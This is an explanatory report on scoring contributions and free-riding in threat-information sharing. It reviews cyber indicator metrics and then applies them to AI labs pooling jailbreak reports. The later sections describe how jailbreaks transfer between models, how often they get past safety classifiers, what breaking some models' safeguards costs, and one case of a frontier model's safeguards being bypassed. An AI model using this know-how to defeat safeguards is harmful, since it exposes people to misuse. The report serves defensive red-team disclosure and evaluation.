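Naugle, Silva and Aamir (2017), in *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, built a computer simulation of how a sharing programme develops, modelling the decisions of managers and security staff in each organisation. In the simulation, free-riding made sharing more volatile and less beneficial early on, but the programme was likely to succeed later anyway because of cost savings and a growing sense that the information was useful. If AI labs behave in the same way, a pool shouldn't expel members over a poor first year.

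The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and little data supports such assumptions. Bier and Bernard (2014), in *Validating a Hybrid Cognitive-System Dynamics Model of Team Interaction*, explain that few working sharing programmes existed and that the people in them were wary of discussing how they made decisions. The Sandia group therefore also studied teams in a security training game and used the findings to inform its model of real programmes.

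In the main simulation of that game, six equally skilled teams began by putting 25% of their effort into cooperation but soon cut back, because none of them yet knew much that the others could use. They cooperated more once they had learned more and the problems had become harder, then returned to their own work as time ran out. None of these changes required bad faith. A new pool of AI labs might follow a similar pattern, with little sharing at first and less whenever a big product launch takes up everyone's time.

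### Finding the cause

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* adds reasons that the Swiss survey didn't ask about. Firms may fear breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping their competitors, or seeing their sales or share price fall. The table lists these alongside the causes above and gives a sign for each. The signs are inferences from how sharing works, so an assessor should treat them as clues rather than proof.

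| Cause | Sign that marks it |
|---|---|
| Few attacks seen | The lab catches test attacks, but finds almost nothing when it searches its logs for other members' indicators |
| Weak detection | The same search turns up abuse that the lab had missed, or outsiders keep finding the abuse first |
| Lawyers' refusal | Analysts write reports that stall in legal review, and the refusals concern particular kinds of data, such as account details |
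| Fear of exposure | The lab reports attackers freely but its own weaknesses only after fixing them, and shares more when the pool hides its name |
| Lack of staff | Reports arrive late, in bursts and with little context, and the lab leaves much of what it receives unused |
| Deliberate withholding | The lab found a threat and acted on it, had the staff and legal clearance to report it, and sent nothing, while drawing heavily on the pool |

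A log search can separate several of these causes. Suppose an assessor gives three labs the same 100 indicators from other members, and each lab checks whether they appear in its past records. Lab A finds two of them, so it probably saw few of these attacks. Lab B finds 40 but had noticed only four at the time, which points to weak detection. Lab C also finds 40, but it had noticed 35 and reported only three. Because Lab C knew about most of this abuse and didn't report it, the assessor should next ask whether anyone drafted a report and, if so, who stopped it.

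The search can miss activity because labs may have deleted old logs, and a lab with something to hide could search carelessly. The test also uses only threats that another member found and reported, so it can't reveal an attack that one lab saw and kept to itself. A lab's own publications may reveal some of these attacks. If a lab announces that it banned a criminal group's accounts six months ago, and it never reported them to the pool, the assessor has a specific case to ask about.

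Several causes can be present at once, and a lab that withholds deliberately has an incentive to blame its lawyers or its workload. The pool can test an excuse by removing the obstacle. It could lend an analyst to a lab that says it lacks staff, or let a lab that is wary of sharing widely report only to the pool's own staff. The Swiss centre already does something like the second, according to the earlier paper by Mermoud and colleagues, by letting members choose whether to share with its staff, with selected peers in their industry or with everyone. If a lab starts to contribute once the obstacle is gone, the excuse was probably genuine. If nothing changes, deliberate withholding becomes more likely, although the lab may have a second problem that it didn't mention. A wealthy developer that cites a lack of staff year after year also fits the definition of free-riding, because it has chosen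 not to contribute more when it could.

A lab with better safeguards may also have less to report. If its model resists most jailbreaks, it will have fewer successful ones to share, and attackers may move to an easier target. A scheme that counted only successful jailbreaks would then rank this lab below a careless one whose model users break every day. The safer lab has good reason to report few successes, but its logs may still contain many failed attempts. It can share those, because a method that failed against its model could work against another lab's.

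## Measuring the quality of cyber threat indicators

Judging members by the quality of their contributions requires numerical scores for properties such as correctness and novelty. In *Beyond Free Riding*, Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017) proposed a scoring method called Quality of Indicators (QoI). They worried about members who submit large amounts of raw data because it is less work than preparing something useful. A shorter version, *QoI* by Park, Alasmary and colleagues (2018), uses the same formulas and malware families.

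### How QoI scores a member

The method needs a person, body or system to rate contributions. This assessor starts with a reference dataset of malicious files that analysts have checked by hand. Each file has a label, such as the name of its malware family (a group of closely related malicious programs), and a list of features, such as its size, its type and the changes it makes to a computer.

The assessor uses this dataset to train a classifier, a program that predicts a file's label from its features. The classifier averages the features of each family's files and gives a new file the label of the family whose average is closest. The assessor can therefore check a file that isn't in the reference dataset, as long as the dataset contains enough files from the same family.

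Suppose a member now submits some files, each with a label. The assessor calculates four scores:

- Correctness (*C*) is the share of the member's labels that match the classifier's predictions. If 8 of 10 match, *C* is 0.8.
- Relevance (*R*) depends on how much the recipients care about each kind of malware. Malware aimed at particular organisations has a weight of 5, trojans have 3, and programs for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, have 1. Any other label gets 0.
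- Utility (*U*) depends on how specific the labels are. A complete label, such as the family name "Avzhan", has a weight of 5. A generic one, such as "trojan", has 2, and an incomplete one, such as "suspicious", has 1.
- Uniqueness (*N*) is the share of the member's files that no other member submitted.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

QoI = *w*C·*C* + *w*R·*R* + *w*U·*U* + *w*N·*N*

The four weights (*w*C, *w*R, *w*U and *w*N) say how much each score matters, and each community can choose its own.

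### Results from antivirus companies

The researchers tried the method on labels that antivirus companies had given to malicious files on VirusTotal between mid-2011 and mid-2013. They treated each company as a member of a sharing community. The files came from 11 families:

| Kind of malware | Relevance weight | Families (number of files) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 5 | ShadyRAT (1,287), Getkys (953), DNSCalc (403), Lurid (399) | 3,042 |
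| Trojan | 3 | Zeus (1,975), ZeroAccess (568) | 2,543 |
| Denial of service | 1 | Avzhan (3,458), Darkness (1,878), Ddoser (502), N0ise (431), jkddos (333) | 6,602 |

Volume and quality scores often differed. Three companies, labelled vendors 11, 18 and 20, had very high volumes but QoI scores close to zero. Vendors 14, 57 and 58 had high QoI scores but scored 15% to 75% lower on volume. Park and colleagues show the same pattern in a chart of 47 vendors, where two scored low on quality despite high volume and at least three scored well despite low volume.

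A vendor could also score high on one measure and low on others. Vendors 51, 53 and 59 had high utility because they gave files specific names, but those names were mostly wrong, and the vendors' relevance was negligible. A scheme that rewarded only detailed labels would have ranked these vendors near the top.

### Does a low score mean free-riding?

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues describe vendors with high volume and low QoI as potential free-riders, but their data can't show this because the labels are antivirus scanner output. Nobody had submitted them to an ISAC or chosen which to withhold. An antivirus product is also meant to block malicious files, which it can do without naming their families. A company that labels an Avzhan file "Trojan.Win32.ServStart" loses points, but its customers may be just as safe.

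Contributors acting in good faith can also submit bad labels, because labelling is hard. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who routinely produce and share threat information. Thirteen of them said it was a challenge to separate malicious indicators from noisy attack data, and ten said the same of matching attackers' behaviour to standard categories. The same paper cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. A company that analyses threats and shares nothing is the most obvious candidate for free-riding, but it would not appear in a dataset of submitted labels.

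The scores also depend heavily on the reference dataset. Analysts at a single organisation vetted the files, and the classifier covered only the 11 families. It gives every file the label of the nearest known family, so a member who correctly identified a twelfth family would score zero for correctness. This is a serious flaw in a method for rewarding useful contributions, because a new threat is often the one recipients most need to hear about. The researchers also give a formula for the classifier's error rate but no measured result, so some of the labels marked wrong may have been right.

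The same verdicts can score very differently against different references. In tests from February 2025, *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence Accuracy Completeness Relevance and Freshness* compared weighted verdicts on 600 indicators with those of three services. The weighted verdicts matched AlienVault's for 87.4% of the indicators, VirusTotal's for 79.4% and MetaDefender's for only 39.6%. A member who always agreed with the weighted verdict would score well against AlienVault and poorly against MetaDefender.

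Al-Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using several assessors and taking a majority vote. They cite earlier work on the Zeus malware in which it took about six antivirus companies to detect nearly every sample, and 18 to label nearly every sample correctly. A small pool may not have that many members.

### Errors in the formulas

The relevance formula is wrong as printed. The text describes an average, but the formula divides the total weight of a member's files by the total weight of all the possible labels. For the 11 families, that divisor is 4 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 31, however many files the member submits. Ten correctly labelled targeted files would score 50/31, or about 1.6, while a thousand correctly labelled denial-of-service files, the least relevant kind, would score about 32. Correctness can't exceed 1, so a relevance score of 32 would far outweigh it.

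The simplest correction is to divide by the number of files times the highest weight, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers' charts show normalised scores, so they may have used a better formula than the one they printed. The error favours high-volume vendors, but some of those still scored close to zero, so it doesn't explain the main finding.

The researchers also gave a file no relevance points if its label was wrong, so each mistake lowered a member's scores for both correctness and relevance. This double penalty may be reasonable if mistakes are very harmful, but it makes correctness count for more than its stated weight suggests.

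The researchers did not test uniqueness because they considered it trivial to assess. Their printed formula for uniqueness contradicts their definition, since it checks whether a member's file is in the pool after that member's files have been removed, so any reward would go to duplicates. The researchers also don't report the four weights behind their overall scores, so nobody can recalculate the ranking from the paper.

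### Scoring without a reference dataset

*A Quantitative Evaluation of Trust in the Quality of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Schaberreiter, Kupfersberger and colleagues, 2019) avoids the reference dataset by comparing sources mainly with one another. Some of its ten proposed measures cover things that QoI doesn't score, such as context and speed.

One measure of quality, "extensiveness", is the average share of optional fields that a source fills in. In a worked example, three messages fill in 10 of 47, 22 of 193 and 54 of 172 optional fields, an average of 21%. This is an easy way to check for context, but a member could raise its score by filling the fields with useless information.

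Their formula for speed barely distinguishes fast sources from slow ones. It divides the time of the earliest report by the time of the source's own report, and they suggest expressing both as, for example, seconds since 1970. By 2019 that count was above 1.5 billion, so a report that arrived a month late would still score about 0.998 out of 1. Another formula lowers a source's score when the source retracts an error, which could discourage members from correcting mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that frequent retractions might instead be a sign of quality. They had not yet tested the method on real feeds.

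### Six measures for comparing feeds

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) used real feeds. They defined six measures and did not combine them into one score. In the table, *n*(*A*) is the number of different indicators in feed *A*, and *A* − *B* is the set of indicators in *A* but not in *B*.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | *n*(*A*) | How much the feed contains |
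| Differential contribution | *n*(*A* − *B*) / *n*(*A*) | How much of *A* is missing from one other feed |
| Exclusive contribution | *n*(*A* − all other feeds) / *n*(*A*) | How much of *A* is in no other feed |
| Latency | time in *A* − earliest time in any feed | How late *A* lists an indicator |
| Accuracy | at most *n*(*A* − *F*) / *n*(*A*), where *F* is a set of items that should not be there | How many false alarms to expect |
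| Coverage | *n*(*A* and *T*) / *n*(*T*), where *T* is a set of known threats | How much of a threat the feed catches |

Differential contribution depends on which feed is measured against the other. If *A* has 100 indicators and *B* has those same 100 plus 900 others, *A* scores 0 against *B* because it has nothing new for *B*'s subscribers, while *B* scores 0.9 against *A* because 900 of its 1,000 indicators would be new to *A*'s subscribers.

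The coverage formula in the table uses the overlap between the feed and the known threats, as Li and colleagues did in their results. Their printed definition instead compares the feed's total size with the number of known threats. That gives only an upper limit on coverage, and adding junk to the feed could raise it.

The study covered 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, which are fingerprints of malicious files, from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, through which hundreds of organisations share threat data.

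| Type of feed | Feeds | Smallest and largest volume | Median exclusive contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 9 | 1,572 to 425,967 | 62.0% |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 8 | 2,600 to 180,034 | 90.9% |
| Password guessing | 9 | 10,142 to 542,167 | 62.7% |
| Malware servers | 11 | 185 to 234,470 | 61.0% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 5 | 737 to 305,020 | 97.5% |
| Spam | 5 | 11,292 to 543,583 | 90.5% |
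| File hashes | 8 | 17 to 944,257 | 98.4% |

Most indicators appeared in only one feed. Even among scanning feeds, which overlapped more than most, 73% of addresses appeared in only one. The result was similar in 43 address feeds from 2016, so it wasn't specific to one year.

### Were larger feeds better?

Larger feeds were not consistently faster. The second-smallest scanning feed was no slower than several that added more than ten times as many addresses a day. Among the password-guessing feeds, the one that added the second-most addresses a day was the slowest. Li and colleagues could compare latency only where feeds overlapped enough, so they report little about speed for most other types of threat.

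Accuracy had no strong link with volume either. To find obvious errors, the researchers looked for addresses that no internet traffic could have reached, and for addresses belonging to popular websites and shared hosting networks. Of the 47 feeds, 33 had at least one unreachable address, and in 13 of these more than 1% of the addresses were unreachable. A company that blocked every address on some feeds would have cut off addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing. These checks catch only blatant mistakes, so a feed that passes them may still contain many subtler ones.

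An assessor should know what a feed is for. For example, almost 79% of the addresses in one paid spam feed were unreachable. This may have been deliberate rather than a sign of poor quality, because some spam feeds intentionally list unused addresses that belong to criminals.

The file-hash results are mixed. The largest feed, from Facebook's exchange, had 944,257 hashes, but VirusTotal's scanners flagged only 12% of those the researchers checked, according to the paper's table (the text gives 37%). The scanners flagged 99.9% in a feed with 39,702 hashes. But some of the smallest feeds did very badly, and in one with 267 hashes the scanners flagged only one.

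Larger feeds did have a clear advantage in coverage when the researchers compared the scanning feeds with a "telescope", a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that records whoever tries to contact them. All nine feeds together still caught less than 2% of the about 20.7 million scanners the telescope recorded, and only around 10% of the more active ones. So volume can matter when a recipient wants to catch as much of a known threat as possible, but it is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy or speed.

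A feed that did well on one measure didn't reliably do well on the others, so the best feed depends on what it will be used for. An analyst investigating a break-in can tolerate some false alarms in return for good coverage, whereas a firewall that blocks addresses automatically needs accuracy and speed.

People who buy threat information seem to care most about saving time. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services. The interviewees valued smaller, carefully chosen sets of indicators because these saved their analysts time, and they worried less about threats the sets missed. They mostly judged services informally and didn't calculate measures like those of Li and colleagues. The sample was small, but the interviews suggest that an assessor should ask recipients how much work an indicator caused them.

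A single set of relevance weights for a whole pool would not reflect differences between recipients. For example, the Virus Bulletin conference talk *Stop the flood* points out that information is often more useful in the region where it was gathered.

### Rewarding novelty or rewarding confirmation

Facebook's low detection rate could mean that its feed was full of mistakes. The rate could also be low because, as Li and colleagues suggest, antivirus companies rarely see threats aimed specifically at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions. If so, many of the unconfirmed hashes identified real threats and were especially valuable, because no other feed had them.

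Members can game any score for quality too. Exclusive contribution rewards a member for indicators that no one else submits, so a member could get a perfect score by inventing its entire submission. Requiring confirmation from another member would stop this, but it would also deny credit to a member who was the only one to see a real attack.

Real indicators often go unconfirmed by a second source. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid vendors that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, and found that on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups overlapped. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second did so about a month after the first. If a pool gave credit only for confirmed indicators, most would get none, and many of the rest would get it too late to encourage fast reporting.

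Meier, Gugelmann and colleagues (2018) designed FeedRank to reward both novelty and confirmation. It credits each entry to the feed that listed it first, and raises that feed's score further if other feeds list the entry later. If feed *Y* lists 20 addresses and 10 of them later appear in feed *X*, then *X* has confirmed 50% of *Y*'s entries. This confirmation counts for more if *X* itself has a high score, much as Google's PageRank ranks a website higher when important sites link to it.

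To test this, the researchers followed 27 real feeds for almost 12 days and added two fake ones. One listed 50,000 random addresses every hour, and the other copied the two best feeds an hour after they updated. On simple measures such as size, the random feed came first and the copying feed third. FeedRank ranked them 16th and 20th, which is a big improvement, though the random feed still finished above several real ones. When they ranked feeds by confirmation alone, the random feed came last.

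FeedRank is vulnerable to members who collude. Two members could agree to confirm each other's invented indicators, and in a pool of six they would make up a third of the membership. A member who copies an indicator quickly enough may also seem to have found it at the same time as its real source. Meier and colleagues suggest planting a few harmless fake entries, since a copier will probably repeat them. FeedRank also can't distinguish a real indicator that only one member saw from an invented one, because no other member confirms either.

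Someone has to directly examine indicators that no other source lists. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that finds indicators in social media posts, and compares the system's output with six public feeds. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in those feeds, the system found 18.7% first. This is good evidence of useful novelty because other sources listed them too. For the other indicators, the paper states that absence from the feeds alone doesn't show that they are malicious or correct, and the researchers checked quality by hand.

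A pool could do the same with a random sample. If a member submits 1,000 exclusive indicators and 40 of 50 sampled ones turn out to be real, the pool can estimate that about 800 of the 1,000 deserve credit. It should treat unchecked indicators as unknown, neither wrong nor valuable.

### How the weights can change the ranking

Even when a pool has reliable measures, someone still has to decide how much each one matters. For example, two hypothetical members that submit ten files each could be scored using QoI, with relevance and utility both divided by their highest weight of 5.

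Member A submits ten files and labels them all correctly with complete names, but all ten are denial-of-service programs and only two are new to the pool. Its relevance is 10 × 1 / 50 = 0.2. Member B submits ten targeted files, nine of which are new. It labels six correctly with complete names and gives the other four generic labels that don't match. Wrong labels score zero for relevance, so its relevance is 6 × 5 / 50 = 0.6. Its utility is (6 × 5 + 4 × 2) / 50 = 0.76.

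| | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Utility | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Uniqueness | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| QoI with equal weights (0.25 each) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| QoI with weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, Member B scores higher. If the pool raises the weight of correctness to 0.6 and sets the others as in the last row, Member A scores higher by a wide margin, although neither member's contributions have changed. If the other three weights stay equal to one another, Member A overtakes Member B when correctness has a weight of about 0.42.

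The first set of weights would suit recipients who investigate targeted attacks and can correct a bad label themselves. The second would suit recipients whose software responds automatically based on the label, since a wrong label could trigger the wrong response. Members should agree on the weights before they see any scores, because afterwards each will know which weights rank it highest.

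## Defining quality for jailbreak and misuse indicators

A malicious file contains the same code on every computer, so an analyst can label it once. But a jailbreak may work on one lab's model and fail on another's. Even on a single model, the same prompt may be refused once and answered the next time, because language models generate text partly at random. Correctness, relevance, novelty, context and speed are still sensible measures of quality, but an assessor has to test for them differently. Suspect accounts and patterns of behaviour need separate tests, because a mistaken report of either can cut off an innocent user.

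### Does the jailbreak work?

A jailbreak report is correct if someone else can repeat the jailbreak and get real help with something the model should refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the measured success of a jailbreak depends on the judge used. The study tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and compared three automated judges. A phrase check counted every answer without a stock refusal as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. A language model with a rubric rated how specific and convincing each answer was.

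Translation-based attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the rubric judge. When the researchers read one model's 50 final answers, they found 31 just translated the request back into English. A lab that submitted this attack with the phrase check's 96% success rate would be reporting its test accurately, but the report would be almost worthless.

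The rubric judge scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for specificity (*s*) and for convincingness (*c*), and its score is (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8. An answer with a 4 and a 3 gets 5/8, or 0.625, which passes the threshold of 0.5. This judge makes mistakes too, and the researchers had no independent labels to check it against. It also wasn't always the strictest judge, since it passed one attack 37.3% of the time and the classifier never passed that attack.

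Other scales grade the answer instead of passing or failing it. *D-Judge* (2026) reproduces a rubric with four grades: refusal, vacuous (too vague to be useful), partial success and full success. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores how much prohibited content a model produces from 0 to 100 and feeds the result into an overall score from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). A pool could start with the four grades, because "vacuous" covers the answers that a phrase check wrongly counts as successes.

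The number of tries matters as well. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. One lab could correctly submit it with a success rate of 1% and another with a success rate of 60%, depending on how many tries they count.

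Even a plain request sometimes works if an attacker repeats it. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to an old Meta model 100 times without a jailbreak, and the rubric judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while one researcher's informal reading gave 42%. An assessor should therefore compare a jailbreak with plain asking over the same number of tries. If plain asking succeeds on 25 of 50 requests and the jailbreak on 27, the jailbreak adds very little.

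A short test can also miss a jailbreak that works. A jailbreak that succeeds one time in ten has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The lab should report how many tries it made, on which model and settings, and which judge and threshold it used, so that the assessor can repeat the test before calling the report wrong.

### Does the answer help anyone?

An answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Few assessors could tell a good weapon design from a bad one, and nobody wants them to collect examples. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, broke the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were right. They called the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

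tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusals

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures the share of its accuracy that a model loses under a jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst removed 92% of it in maths, even though they were about equally good at getting an answer. A jailbreak's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful the answers are. An assessor could use this design to test a dangerous jailbreak on harmless questions.

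The tax has turned out to be much lower on more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time lost only 7.7%. The strongest automated attack reduced that version of Opus's accuracy by about 2%. It also got past Anthropic's safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous exchanges) in 92% to 100% of tests on the three models that had them.

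An assessor who saved money by testing on a small model could thus dismiss a jailbreak that would work very well on a large one. The test should use the most capable model that the jailbreak affects. However, these results come from multiple-choice science questions. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over several steps, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, so some jailbreaks may still be poor tools for longer projects.

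### Whose models does it work on?

A jailbreak is relevant to a pool of AI labs if it works on models other than the submitter's. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks that were developed on one open Chinese model, Qwen2.5-14B, and then tried unchanged on others.

| Target model | Developer | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 29.5% |
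| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3 9B | Google | 43.9% |

All of these developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date. But they show that a jailbreak for one lab's model may or may not work on another's.

Similar models tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs drawn from 20 open models and found no very similar pair in which jailbreaks carried over poorly. However, jailbreaks also carried over well between some dissimilar models, so an assessor can use similarity to decide which models to test first but not to rule any out.

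Even a lab's own next model may break on different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models by giving each of 75 base models the same safety training twice. The base models came from three training runs on each of 25 data mixtures. A prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten was just as reliable on the other model from the same base 75.0% of the time. The figure was 60.9% for a model from another training run on the same data and 58.7% for a model trained on different data.

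So most of the drop came from retraining the base model, and changing the data added little. The models had a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than commercial models have. If larger models behave the same way, a pool should retest its jailbreaks whenever a lab trains a new base model, and label each old result with the model version it applied to.

Relevance also depends on how well each recipient is protected. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably breaking four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and found none below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. An assessor should therefore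 record relevance separately for each recipient, because an average could hide a report's high value to one lab.

Labs also disagree about what a model should refuse. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models on biology requests that it thinks a public model should decline, and found that their behaviour differed by more than 90 percentage points. Some of the models dated from 2022, so part of that gap probably reflects their age. Still, if one lab's model freely answers a question that another's refuses, a jailbreak for that question is no use to the first lab. The first lab may benefit from learning that a rival considers the question dangerous, but that is a disagreement about policy, and the assessor shouldn't count it as a vulnerability.

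### When is a jailbreak new?

Chang and colleagues' test set included 1,212 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark. The prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, so they contain at most 91 different methods.

The industry group MLCommons (2026) is building a classification that groups jailbreaks by how they work, and code that lets others regenerate and check each attack. An assessor could use the classification to rank jailbreaks roughly by novelty, with those that open a new branch first, new methods within a known branch second, and rewordings last. But a new jailbreak may not fit any branch, and MLCommons plans to revise the classification as new strategies appear. An assessor who rejected whatever didn't fit would repeat the mistake of the malware classifier that marked every unfamiliar family wrong.

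A more practical test is whether existing defences stop the jailbreak. Defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Suppose a lab submits 1,000 rewordings, and the assessor trains a filter on 20 of them and tests it on the other 980. If the filter blocks 970, the assessor can examine the ten that got through for something new. The other rewordings have some use for testing the filter, but a lab with a language model could generate them itself.

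### What context should a report include?

A useful report identifies which safeguard failed, such as the model's training, a classifier or account monitoring, because each needs a different fix. It should also cover how serious the jailbreak is, how to fix it, and who, if anyone, has used it.

For seriousness, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with industry partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores on four questions:

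- *Capability gain*: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily can an attacker obtain it?

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise (for example, if no quick fix exists) but not lower. The level also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero today.

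A pool can't simply use this scale to score contributors, because it gives more points to jailbreaks that are easier to find. A jailbreak that is all over the internet gets full marks for discoverability, since any attacker can use it. One that took specialists months to find, and that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero, though the other labs may have been unable to find it themselves. Severity should mainly determine how quickly recipients act, and the pool should grade novelty separately.

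Letting labs grade themselves creates a further problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers use private, inconsistent rubrics and have an incentive to understate jailbreaks of their own models. If a pool gave more credit for more severe jailbreaks, submitters would also have a reason to overstate severity, so a self-assigned level is best treated as a claim to check.

A dispute over one real report shows why. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, then, the capability gain was low. Anthropic had an interest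 in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws, as a warning. For years, US agencies used its scores to set repair deadlines, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A federal directive has since replaced that approach with one that considers more of the circumstances. The same jailbreak is also much riskier in a model that can control a company's systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Evidence that someone has used a jailbreak, and a description of where, may therefore help a recipient more than a precise severity score.

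A lab that suggests a fix should include evidence of how often the fix blocks the technique and how often it flags innocent requests, since another lab may not accept the extra refusals. For example, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during routine coding.

The report should also state who may see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) suggests three levels for findings from biology tests: open to the public, limited to trusted experts, and private. These levels govern how to handle information and don't measure its severity, although dangerous findings will often need the more restricted levels.

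### Did it arrive in time?

A jailbreak report is late if recipients have already fixed the flaw or attackers have already learned of it. If a lab fixes its own model in May, reports the jailbreak in June and sees it appear on a public forum in July, its report could still have protected every other lab for a month. An assessor should therefore check whether recipients had already fixed the flaw when the report arrived, and compare the report's date with the dates when the jailbreak was discovered and made public.

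The Fable 5 case has only some of these dates. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, the export controls followed on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the new classifier on 30 June. Anthropic's account doesn't say when Amazon discovered the jailbreak or first told Anthropic about it, so nobody could calculate Amazon's delay from it. A pool would need each submitter to record when it first saw a jailbreak, and the pool could check some of these dates against test logs.

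The Frontier Model Forum warns that official incident reports can be premature if their deadline assumes a finished analysis, and rewarding speed carries the same risk. One solution is to let labs send a brief alert marked as unconfirmed and add the evidence later. The assessor could then judge speed by the alert and correctness by the final version, as long as labs get no credit for alerts they never follow up.

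### Do suspect accounts carry over between services?

An account name from one lab is usually meaningless to another. The recipient needs something both labs can see, such as an internet address, a payment card or a pattern of requests, and the law limits how much of this information labs can exchange. The quality of such an indicator depends on how often it leads the recipient to real abuse.

The best large test of this comes from inside Google. For a 2016 study, *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues collected 45 million internet addresses used to abuse any of six Google services during two weeks in April 2015. The abuse included Gmail spam, fake YouTube likes and the bulk creation of accounts. For each pair of services, they measured how much of the abuse on one came from addresses that the other had flagged within the same 24 hours.

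On average, a service could have caught 14% of its abuse this way. Only 6% of the addresses attacked two or more services in a day, but they accounted for 5% to 43% of the abuse, depending on the service. The best result was for fake accounts, 43% of which came from addresses that had also failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that separate people from programs. But failing a puzzle is weak evidence of abuse. When the researchers used only addresses that failed more than 90% of the time, the share fell to 10%.

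Blocking the flagged addresses would also have blocked many legitimate users. Of the abusive addresses, 62% also carried legitimate traffic, because many people can share one address. A service that blocked every address on another service's list could have turned away up to 16% of its legitimate new users. The lists also went out of date quickly, because 66% of the addresses were abusive on only one day.

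Sharing would be harder for rival labs than for Google's services, which had the same owner and so had no commercial reason to hide anything from one another. Rival labs do have such reasons, and they also define abuse differently. An account that one lab bans for sending thousands of automated requests might be an ordinary business customer at another. Since the result was 14% even under one owner, a shared list of addresses probably wouldn't solve the problem for competitors.

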